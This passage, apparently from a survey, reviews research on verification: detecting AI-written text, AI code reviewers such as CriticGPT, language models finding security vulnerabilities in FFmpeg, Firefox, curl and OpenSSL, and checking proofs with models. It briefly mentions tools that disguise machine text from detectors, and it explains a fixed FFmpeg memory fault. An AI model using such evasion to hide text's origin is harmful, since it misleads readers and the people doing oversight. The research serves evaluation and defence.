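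Greater overlap between human and machine writing is a plausible reason, since scientific prose is fairly uniform whoever writes it. But these misses don't measure that overlap, because a better detector might have caught some of them.

### Readers who use language models for writing

In their main experiment, Russell and colleagues paired 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines with 150 that a language model had written under the same headlines. Freelancers labelled each article as human-written or machine-written, rated their confidence and wrote a paragraph of explanation. Nobody trained them or told them which answers were right.

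Four of the readers rarely used language models, or never used them for writing. On the first 60 articles, they flagged 56.7% of the machine-written ones and about 52% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Their average confidence was still 4 out of 5. Five others, who often used language models for writing or editing, flagged 92.7% of the machine-written articles and about 4% of the human ones.

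These five then read all 300 articles. Some came from a model that was new to them, and in two of the five batches the researchers had tried to disguise the machine's style. Their majority vote was wrong about one article, a machine-written one. Pangram's standard version caught 98% of the machine-written articles and falsely flagged 2% of the human-written ones. GPTZero caught 85.3% of the machine-written articles, and Binoculars caught 66.7% at its more sensitive setting.

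So some people can tell machine writing from human writing. Untrained readers with little experience of language models could not, and many studies of "human" performance test readers like that. Knowing which words to look for seems to matter a good deal. The experts mentioned word choice in 53% of their explanations, more often than sentence structure, grammar or originality. Inexperienced readers also looked at vocabulary, but they treated any fancy word as suspicious, while the experts knew which words the models overused. Ippolito and colleagues' students had trouble noticing unusual word statistics, but the experts had apparently learned to notice some of them through practice.

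However, the result comes from a small, carefully chosen group. Russell and colleagues first found one reader who scored almost perfectly, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Individual catch rates over all 300 articles ranged from 59.3% to 97.3%. One expert took slang and contractions as signs of a human author, and caught only 16.7% of the articles by a newer model, o1-pro, and none of its disguised ones. These failures did not show in the group's vote because the five relied on different clues. The vote flagged none of the 150 human articles, but that is still compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 2%.

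Experience reading essays may not be enough to detect machine-written ones. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at an American master's programme to rate how likely essays were to be machine-written. The officers' AUROC was 0.70, well above chance but far below the experts' level. However, the researchers treated GPTZero's verdicts as correct, so an officer who was right when GPTZero was wrong would have been scored as wrong.

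### Frontier models match the best detector

In November 2026, a team that included Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer returned to the idea of simply asking a language model whether AI wrote a text. For *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), they collected 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. They gave ten models the same prompt and one document at a time, with no web search or sample texts. The prompt asked separately who wrote the prose and who came up with the ideas. It also asked for evidence, with quotations, and an estimate of the share that AI had produced. The team counted an estimate of at least half as a verdict of AI.

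| | Fully machine-written texts caught | False alarms on 9,687 human texts in English | AI-edited human texts labelled as AI prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 10 | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 10 | 82.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 1 | 81.3% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0 | not scored |

The three frontier models match Pangram on fully machine-written text, and Gemini 4 Carbon nearly matches it on human text. Accuracy has risen quickly. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, labelled the prose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2, from late 2025, and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026. At standard prices, GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27 per thousand documents, while Pangram costs $376.

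A detector can catch about 97% of machine texts with almost no false alarms, as these figures show, only if TV is at least about 0.97 for the documents tested. Full-length texts that current models write in their usual styles therefore overlap very little with human writing, even if the theory allows more overlap in the worst case.

The false alarm counts look somewhat better than they otherwise would because they come from a cleaned set. Desai and colleagues left out 2,002 human-labelled documents, including all those not in English, because some might be machine translations. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged about 1% of all 11,689 human-labelled documents, or roughly 117, but only ten of those were in the cleaned English set. Some of the other flags may have been correct. Still, the near-zero rates apply to English text of known origin, and a user with messier documents should expect more flags that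 are hard to interpret.

Because the datasets are public, the models might have seen some of the documents in training. The researchers therefore tested the models on 200 stories from after their training data ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4 percentage points lower than on the older fiction. Claude Opus 5.5 also sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. To see whether such dates affected the verdicts, the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. No more than four verdicts changed for any of the three frontier models on either question, about as many as when the researchers reran the same prompt.

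One of the study's twelve authors, Bradley Emi, works for Pangram Labs, so the study isn't fully independent evidence about Pangram. But other work supports Pangram's low false alarm rate. In Epoch AI's test of 495 human-written passages, Pangram and GPTZero had no false alarms, and Originality.ai had 19. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period in which the researchers expected no AI text.

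Unlike Pangram, prompted models also generate explanations for their verdicts. A reader can confirm that a quoted phrase is in the text, but not that a machine wrote it. Different models' explanations mostly cited the same evidence for a given text but differed more on which piece was decisive, so an explanation may not describe what produced the verdict.

This study had no human judges. The experts in Russell and colleagues' study read articles written by models from 2024, so neither study shows whether practised readers can match the latest detection software on text from the latest models.

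### False alarms on non-native writers

The best-known evidence against text detectors is a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, which Schnell recounts. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. The average false alarm rate was 61.3%. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven, so checking those 18 with another of the detectors would not have cleared their writers (a later section covers how much two verifiers' errors overlap).

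The cause seems to have been the essays' low perplexity. People writing in a second language often use a narrower vocabulary and familiar constructions, which a language model can easily predict. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the false alarm rate fell to 11.6%.

Those detectors are now out of date, and the best current ones do much better. In the admissions study, GPTZero flagged almost no essays from the three years before ChatGPT, and Isley and colleagues found no sign that its false alarm rate was higher for international applicants or people who had taken an English test. Desai and colleagues' corpus contained 657 essays by learners of English. If those essays stayed in the cleaned set, Pangram flagged none of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which raised ten false alarms in all, flagged at most 1.5% of them.

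In *Style as a Confound* (August 2026), Park, Jeong and Kim ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false alarm rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for a simple test of how highly a language model ranks each word. The 100.0% rate shows little about non-native writing in particular, because a detector that flags everything clearly has the wrong threshold for this material. The range mainly shows that AI detectors differ too much to share one false alarm rate.

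The more informative part of the study compares each manuscript with a version that a professional editor had corrected. The author and content stayed the same within each of the 135,389 pairs. Editing raised the false alarm rate of Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker relative of DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered that of MAGE, a trained discriminator, from 16.7% to 7.6%. More extensive editing went with larger shifts in score. This suggests that the detectors respond to more than who wrote a text. Jeong works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The study included no commercial detectors, so it doesn't contradict the better results for Pangram and GPTZero.

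### The Kazakh test

Detectors fail most when used on a language they were not built for. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, collected 3,811 Kazakh passages from before ChatGPT and tested five widely downloaded detectors, all trained on English. One of them, TMR RoBERTa, flagged 81.4% of the human passages in the test set but only 52.2% of the machine-written passages from the main group of models. Its AUROC was 0.292, which means it usually rated human passages as more likely to be machine-written than the passages that actually were.

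The other four had false alarm rates between 0% and 59.3%, and the one with no false alarms also caught no machine text. When Ozaman adjusted the thresholds so that each detector flagged about 1% of human passages in a separate sample, none caught more than 1.3% of machine text.

The human passages varied in quality. Ozaman, a native speaker, checked a random sample of 52 and judged only 33 sound, because others had missing text or read like translations. But TMR RoBERTa flagged 28 of those 33, so poor data does not explain the result.

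The choice of language models also affected how well a likelihood test worked. On Kazakh text, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.931 with one pair of models and 0.509, about the same as guessing, with another.

Training on Kazakh helped a lot, but it introduced a shortcut similar to the silences in the speech collections. One discriminator that Ozaman trained flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages at its default threshold and 24.4% of passages cut to their first 50 words. The machine-written passages in its training data were shorter than the human ones, so it had probably learned to treat short length as a sign of machine text. A final version, with thresholds set for each length and other corrections, flagged 0.9% of human passages. It caught 85.2% of machine text from the models it had trained on, but only 61.3% from two models built for Kazakh. These figures are somewhat optimistic because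 Ozaman chose the final settings after seeing test results.

Commercial detectors also do worse outside English, though the drop is smaller. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of non-English machine text, about twice the 36.3% that an open detector caught on the same texts. Pangram misses more machine text outside English, whereas the English-trained detectors wrongly flagged human writing in Kazakh.

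### Text that a person and a model both wrote

Each text discussed so far has had one author. But many people now write a draft and ask a model to improve it, and researchers and companies disagree about what to call the result.

Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, however light the edit. In one of their datasets, the lightest edits changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain threshold. The two definitions label some documents differently, so Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on edited text. The strict definition partly explains why their frontier models scored lower on edited text, at 81% to 83%, since a text with 2% of its words changed contains very little evidence of the change. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that a model has rewritten,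 and it has a separate "mixed" category.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, show that a detector's measured accuracy depends heavily on whether human writing refined by a model counts as machine-written. They took 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015 and asked a model to refine each one. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64.4% of the refined versions and GPTZero flagged 37.6%.

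Pangram flagged 64.4% of these texts, whose origin is not in dispute. That is a rather low detection rate for a journal that forbids AI wording, but an alarmingly high false positive rate for a university that lets students polish their own work with AI. Karr and colleagues take the second view and conclude that detectors penalize acceptable editing. However, they asked the model to rewrite the abstract and make it sound more human, so the figures do not apply to someone who only has a model correct the grammar.

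The same study found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of published abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram's rate was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Any of these flags could be correct, because the authors may have used AI. The absence of flags on the older abstracts suggests that many did, although changes in how people write could also have contributed to the flags on newer ones.

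The way mixed verdicts are scored can also change a detector's reported miss rate. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict on a fully machine-written passage as a miss. Counting it as a catch would have lowered Pangram's miss rate on text imitating specific authors from 10.1% to 6.1%. Tools that rewrite machine text to disguise its origin lower catch rates further, however mixed verdicts are scored.

Desai and colleagues avoided part of the problem by asking about prose and ideas separately. When a model had edited a human text, the three frontier models correctly attributed the ideas to a person 97% to 98% of the time, but they recognised the edited prose much less often. When a person had retold a model's story in their own words, the models correctly attributed the ideas to AI only 62% to 72% of the time. That result rests on just 50 stories, but a teacher who cares mainly about whether students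 think for themselves would want to know about such retellings.

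## Finding faults in program code

Claims about program faults are often easier to check than claims about who wrote a text, because anyone can run the program. Some language models act as critics and look for faults mainly by reading the code, while others run tests to confirm suspected faults. Both approaches catch faults that experienced programmers miss, but critics raise more false alarms.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

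OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on ratings from paid contractors, who may reward faulty code if they don't notice the fault. To help them find faults, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a critic built from a model in the GPT-4 family (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

CriticGPT reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, then writes comments, each tied to a quoted passage. In one example, the task was to write a function that opens files only inside a directory named /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT wrote that a directory with a similar name would also pass. For instance, the path /safedir-old/notes.txt begins with "/safedir" but is outside the directory. The code runs without an error message, so a reviewer can find the fault only by thinking about what the check allows.

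The method had five steps:

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs. They described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts.
2. The same contractors compared four critiques of the altered code, three from language models and one made up of their own descriptions. They rated whether each critique found the inserted bug, whether it invented others, and how good it was overall.
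3. OpenAI trained a reward model, a separate network that predicts the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the critic towards critiques that the reward model scored highly.
5. When the trained critic reviewed new code, a search generated many critiques and picked one.

Inserting bugs made the ratings more reliable, because the raters knew what a good critique should find. Raters often disagreed when they compared critiques of ordinary faulty answers without a description of the bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect the inconsistent ratings were the reason.

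The search in the last step controls how many problems the critic raises. The software forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage, generates four versions of the critique and keeps the two with the highest reward scores. It then extends each of those in four ways, and repeats this until it has done three rounds of extensions. That gives 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques. The software picks the one with the highest value of

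reward score + λ × number of quoted passages,

where λ is a number that the operator sets. A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones.

### CriticGPT and paid reviewers

McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to compare critiques without knowing who or what wrote them. For natural errors, which ChatGPT had made itself, the contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. A person had already noticed each of these errors, so the test left out any that people tend to overlook, which should have favoured the human reviewers. For inserted bugs, contractors preferred the machine critiques more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT also caught many more of the bugs than the human reviewers.

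The 63% figure is a preference rate, so it doesn't measure how many more errors CriticGPT caught. Style may also have swayed the raters, as McAleese and colleagues acknowledge.

The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience in Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, and they could run the code and consult manuals. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the reviewers' poorer results, in order of importance: they wrote fewer comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. The first two reasons suggest that more persistent or more specialised reviewers would have done better. McAleese and colleagues think that some people could surely outperform the models they tested.

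CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer and the critique, and 24% of the time judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but CriticGPT was evidently useful for choosing which answers to check again.

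Another experiment used much harder code. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming-contest problem was correct, and they could not run either one. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers had needed many attempts from ChatGPT to find correct solutions to these problems, but generated only one critique of each solution. They suspect this imbalance explains the result, and a critic with more computing time might have done better.

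### Editing a critic's review

CriticGPT's main weakness was inventing bugs and raising trivial points much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues therefore tested teams in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Contractors often deleted comments but added them less often.

On natural errors, the team's critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs. Raters preferred the team's critiques to those by a person working alone 60% of the time, slightly below CriticGPT's 63%, though the difference is within the margin of error. People therefore mostly removed false alarms, and there is little sign that they found bugs the critic had missed.

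Starting from a machine's review may even discourage people from looking for other flaws. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs with planted flaws. They asked each developer to review one program from scratch, one starting from a review by ChatGPT, and one starting from a review that covered every planted flaw. When developers started from ChatGPT's review, they kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They found more minor issues than in reviews from scratch, but not a greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time.

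The complete review, which the researchers presented as machine-written, didn't save time either, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The models are old, but a better critic won't remove this work unless it supplies evidence that is quicker to check.

### Code review agents in 2025 and 2026

CriticGPT read short pieces of code in isolation and could not run them. Newer reviewers are agents that can open and search other files in a project and run commands. They usually review a proposed change before a developer merges it into the shared code.

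*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how many known bugs such agents catch. The researchers collected 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change had introduced a bug that developers later fixed. Human reviewers had pointed out half of the bugs before the merge. The other half were reported after the merge, and the researchers traced each one to the change that caused it. They did not tell the agents that the changes contained bugs. A bug counted as caught if a majority of three language models, acting as judges, matched it to one of the agent's five most serious comments.

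| Model | Bugs that reviewers caught before the merge | Bugs found only after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |

The best agent found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, at an average cost of about $3 per review. It did not find a fifth of the bugs that the reviewers had caught. Progress has been fast. Claude Opus 4.6 was the leading Claude model in February 2026, and Claude Opus 5 came out that July.

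Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, the best agent 72%, and the two together 82%. The human figure is 50% because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed. The 82% is the average of 100% for the caught bugs and 64.2% for the missed ones. Their initial search found similar numbers of both kinds, but it sampled and filtered them differently, so it is weak evidence of how many bugs human reviewers normally catch. Some of the missed bugs may also have come from changes that nobody reviewed carefully.

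People and agents seem to miss different bugs. In a statistical comparison, people's odds of catching a maintainability problem, such as code that will be hard to change later, were 2.7 times the agents' odds. For severe bugs, people's odds were less than half the agents'.

The agents did best when the bug was visible in the changed lines. They struggled with large changes and with bugs that depended on code elsewhere, and they sometimes relied on a misleading comment or description. On 800 further changes from a company's private code, catch rates fell by up to 25.5%. Fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, but that explained only about a fifth of the drop. Some of the public code may also have been in the models' training data, while the private code certainly was not, so the public results may somewhat overstate the agents' ability.

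Other tests give lower catch rates. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that the best agents caught only about a third of 174 known defects. But the strongest model tested was GPT-5.2, and all of the defects were found after the code was merged. Claude Opus 4.6 caught a similar share of such bugs in Yang and colleagues' test, so the two studies agree better than their headline figures suggest. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human reviewers' comments into executable tests and found that review tools identified about 40% of the issues. That test was stricter, because another AI agent had to be able to fix the code by following the review.

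### Useful comments and missed bugs

A code reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss nearly all the defects. In a study by Pereira and colleagues, judges rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial Google product, as useful, but it caught only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged the tool by how useful its comments were would probably think it was doing well.

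Yang and colleagues' study has the opposite gap, as it gives no precision figure. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the researchers checked only whether any of them matched the known bug. The others could have been real bugs, false alarms or matters of taste.

OpenAI deliberately gave up some catches to make its later reviewer more precise. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if

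P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is above zero. Suppose that a comment takes ten minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another five. If the bug would cost an hour to fix later, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 23% chance of being right. If the bug would cost only 12 minutes, the chance needs to be at least 88%. A sensible reviewer should therefore report serious bugs on much weaker evidence than minor ones.

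A GPT-5 code reviewer caught more critical issues, with fewer false alarms, when it could read the whole project and run code. Trębacz and colleagues report that code authors make changes after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% for changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, compared with 53% for human-written changes. In a separate test on known issues, the reviewer caught a smaller share in the agent's code than in human code. The agent and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so they may share some blind spots, but the agent's code and human code could also contain different kinds of bug.

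Across open-source projects, developers seem less receptive. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations up to November 2025 and found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Adoption is a poor substitute for precision, though, because developers may have ignored some correct suggestions without considering them. When an AI agent started a conversation, it ended with the agent's first comment 85% to 87% of the time. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), another study of responses to these agents, cites earlier work in which 60% to 70% of AI comments went unresolved.

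Most of these disputes arise because someone has to read a comment and decide whether to believe it. Agents could often settle them by running the code, but they rarely do so during reviews. In Yang and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps.

### Fuzzing and AddressSanitizer

Long before language models could review code, programmers used fuzzing to find faults automatically. A fuzzer runs a program on millions of random or slightly altered inputs and detects crashes. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reaches. They keep the inputs that reach new parts and alter those further, which gets them deeper into the program than random inputs would.

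Watching for crashes misses some faults in languages such as C and C++, in which a program can write past the end of a block of memory and keep running. The damage may appear much later or not at all. To expose these faults, a programmer can compile the program with AddressSanitizer, which adds a check before almost every memory access. It records which bytes the program may use and surrounds each block with a forbidden gap. If the program touches a forbidden byte, AddressSanitizer stops it and reports where the access happened.

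A report from AddressSanitizer is very strong evidence of a fault. But the tool checks only the memory accesses that happen in a particular run, so something else has to find an input that triggers the fault. A fuzzer does this largely by trial and error, while a person or a language model can work out from the code which input to try.

### How a language model searches for faults

Carlini and colleagues used a simple procedure to test Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. They put a program and its source code in a container isolated from the internet and asked the model to find a security vulnerability, meaning a fault that an attacker could use. The model read the code, formed a hypothesis, and ran the program to test it. If the test failed, it could add debugging code or try another idea. At the end, it reported either no fault or a fault with an input and instructions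 for reproducing it.

To keep copies of the model from repeatedly finding the same fault, the researchers assigned each copy a different file. The model had first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting fault, and the copies searched the highest-rated files first. A final copy then checked whether each reported fault was real and important. Professional security reviewers also checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

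The fault mentioned earlier in the video library FFmpeg, which its developers have since fixed, shows what this adds to fuzzing. The H.264 video format divides each frame into one or more slices, and each slice into small blocks of pixels. When FFmpeg decodes a block, it sometimes needs pixels from the block next to it, but only if both belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of the slice number for each block position. Each entry is a 16-bit number from 0 to 65,535, and FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535 to mean "no slice here".

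The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits, so it can go much higher. Numbering starts at 0, so a frame with 65,536 slices has a slice numbered 65,535, the same as the marker. When the decoder processes a block in that slice and looks at an empty position beside it, the numbers match. The decoder then treats a nonexistent block as a real neighbour and writes outside the memory it is allowed to use.

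Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so nobody would meet this fault in normal use. A fuzzer would practically never trigger it either, because it would have to build a single frame with tens of thousands of valid slices, and nothing would guide it towards one, since the ten-thousandth slice runs much the same code as the hundredth. Someone reading the code can find the fault without building such a frame, by noticing that the two numbers have different sizes and asking what happens when the larger one reaches the marker.

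According to Carlini and colleagues, the marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Human reviewers could have noticed the mismatch at any time since then, but it is one small detail in a very large program, and they had no particular reason to look there. The model had an advantage partly because it could look everywhere. Anthropic ran it on FFmpeg several hundred times, for roughly $10,000, and found several other vulnerabilities.

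### Reports confirmed by running the code and by reading it

In the earlier project on the Firefox browser, all 112 reports from Claude Opus 4.6 proved real, which shows how few false alarms an execution test can allow. But a real fault is not always a security vulnerability. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had asked for all the crashing inputs in bulk, even those that might not matter for security. Of the 112 faults, 22 were vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity.

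A scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, produced much less certain reports. An outside user with access to Mythos Preview ran the scan in May 2026. The model read about 178,000 lines of code and rechecked each suspected fault by rereading the source, without running the code to confirm it. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that he and other members of curl's security team spent several hours reviewing them and found one low-severity vulnerability, one ordinary bug, and three false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already described.

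| | Firefox, confirmed by running | curl, confirmed by reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 112 | 5 |
| Real faults | 112 | 2 |
| Security vulnerabilities | 22 | 1 |

The execution test did far better when judged by real faults, but about a fifth of the reports were vulnerabilities in both cases. A crash can prove that a fault exists without showing whether an attacker could use it. The comparison is a little unfair to the Firefox reports, because Ben Asher and colleagues did not claim that each one was a vulnerability, whereas the curl findings were all presented as vulnerabilities.

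The curl result may also understate how well a model can find faults by reading code. The report described about twenty other bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found "barely any false positives" among them. So the model was fairly good at spotting code that misbehaved, and its mistakes were mainly about which problems threatened security. Five reports are also too few to estimate precision. And curl's developers had fuzzed it for years and had already fixed 200 to 300 bugs found with other AI tools, which left few flaws to find and would lower any verifier's precision.

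Mozilla's experience is better evidence that execution tests reduce false alarms. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) recounts that Mozilla's engineers had used older models, such as GPT-4, to read code for vulnerabilities, but got too many false alarms for this to work at scale. They later built a system in which the model writes and runs tests, which let it discard suspected vulnerabilities that it could not reproduce. The models had also improved greatly in the meantime, so the tests account for only part of the improvement.

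Evidence that people can run also saves work for whoever receives a report. The Firefox team told Ben Asher and colleagues that small test cases, detailed demonstrations of the fault and proposed fixes had made the reports trustworthy. By contrast, Stenberg's team had to work through each of the five curl reports by hand.

### Old faults in Firefox and OpenSSL

Mozilla found and fixed 271 security bugs for Firefox 150 using Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. One resembled the FFmpeg fault, because a web page with a table of more than 65,535 rows could overflow a 16-bit number. Fuzzers had missed it for years. Some other bugs were 15 or 20 years old.

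Mozilla usually gives a high severity rating to any fault with certain symptoms in AddressSanitizer, without checking whether an attack would work, because it would rather overrate a harmless fault than miss a dangerous one. All 271 are fixed bugs, and Mozilla's account does not include the number of reports its engineers rejected. The figure therefore shows that the system finds many real faults, but it can't be used to calculate precision or a catch rate.

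OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, is a similar case. In January 2026 its maintainers released fixes for twelve vulnerabilities, and AISLE (2026), a security company, announced that its researchers had found all twelve with an AI system. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account that three of them dated from between 1998 and 2000. Those three had gone undetected despite millions of hours of computer time spent on fuzzing and audits by teams including Google's.

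AISLE has a commercial interest in this account, but OpenSSL's own list, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, supports at least part of it. The entry for one of the twelve vulnerabilities credits two AISLE researchers and someone from another organisation.

People may still have been able to see these faults. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Mozilla has seen no bug from Mythos Preview that an elite human researcher could not have found. Such researchers reason through the code to find faults that fuzzers miss, but they are scarce and the work is slow. Mozilla made this judgment after seeing the bugs, and a fault is much easier to understand once someone has pointed it out, but the judgment is still good evidence that the bugs were within human understanding. Stenberg similarly found that AI tools turn up new examples of familiar kinds of error, and he had not seen one report a new kind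 of vulnerability.

These finds also give a one-sided comparison, because they include only faults that people had missed and a machine then found. Measuring what the machine misses requires a set of known faults, such as Yang and colleagues' collection. Ben Asher and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on old Firefox vulnerabilities, and it reproduced a high percentage of them, but they could not rule out that it had seen some during training.

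### Faults that an execution test cannot show

AddressSanitizer can only report memory errors, and the faulty check for /safedir causes none. The program would run under AddressSanitizer without any report while opening a file that it should have refused. To catch the fault, someone would have to write a test that checks whether the program refuses a similarly named directory, and a programmer who thought of that test would probably have written the check correctly. Such tests can also be wrong, as some in well-known benchmarks are.

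Design faults are harder still to find, because every part of the program may do what its author intended. Browsers such as Firefox run the code that displays web pages in a restricted process, so that an attacker who takes it over cannot reach the rest of the computer. In one bug that Mozilla published, this process could send an image to a more trusted part of the browser for decoding. This was dangerous only if the image decoder also had a fault, and nobody had shown that it did. With no crash to observe, the model had to reason about which parts of the browser should trust which others.

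Even a successful test depends on its assumptions. When Mozilla tested for ways to escape the restricted process, it let the model alter the code running inside that process, as an attacker who had already taken control of it could. A crash in such a test is real, but an attacker would first need a separate fault to take control of the process.

Whether a behaviour is a fault may depend on what the developers promised. The three false alarms in the curl scan concerned documented behaviour, so running the program would not have settled the disagreement. An AI reader can help because it can compare code with comments, documentation and published standards. Stenberg lists this ability among the main advantages of AI tools over older code analysers.

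If a requirement is missing, there may be nothing to run and no document to compare with the code. A program can pass every test and still lack a feature its users need, such as a way to delete their data. Human reviewers sometimes catch such omissions by asking what a change is for. In Zhong and colleagues' study, more than 95% of AI comments suggested code improvements or pointed out defects, while people also asked about the code's purpose, discussed testing and shared knowledge about the project.

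## Checking written proofs and research papers with language models

Anyone can confirm a fault in a program by running it, but someone has to read a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose and judge each step. A proof checker could judge the steps mechanically if the proof were in a formal language (the subject of the next section), but translating research mathematics into one can take experts months or years. Most new proofs therefore still depend on human readers and, increasingly, on language models acting as critics.

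### Why prose is hard to check

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, identify precision and modularity as two properties that make formal proofs easy to check and that ordinary proofs often lack. Each step of a precise proof has exactly one meaning, whereas a phrase like "by symmetry" leaves the reader to work out the claim. A modular proof consists of units with stated premises and conclusions, so a checker can verify each unit separately. In an ordinary proof, a step on page 30 may depend on an assumption from page 3, so the reader has to keep the whole argument in mind.

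One example is an AI-written solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution showed that a certain set could not contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later step treated this result as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. But the set {1, −2} meets the first condition and not the second. A reader who remembered the earlier result only roughly could easily accept the later step.

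Fluent writing makes errors in proofs harder to find. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, notes that such models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental error that takes an expert a long time to find. Models also tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, since both can involve only a couple of symbols. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics preprints and withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that the cause was a sign error and that none of the three came with a formal proof.

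### Asking whether a whole proof is correct

The obvious way to check a proof with a language model is to ask the model whether the proof is correct. This can work poorly even when the model is good at mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues cite a study of Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad but was only 50% accurate at grading Olympiad proofs.

Early results on research papers were worse. The 2025 test by Son and colleagues used errors that authors had admitted. The best model caught 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a listed error. Over eight runs, each model rarely found the same errors again. Models have improved greatly since then, but the method has its own weaknesses.

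Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, studied these weaknesses in a setting where AI systems produce many candidate proofs, few are valid and experts have time to read only some. Because a filter that rejects valid proofs could lose an important discovery, they capped the false alarm rate, here the share of valid solutions that the verifier rejects, and compared catch rates under that cap. They used two fairly weak models to imitate a situation in which the problems are too hard for the verifier to solve reliably. The results below are for one of them, gpt-oss-120b, unless stated otherwise.

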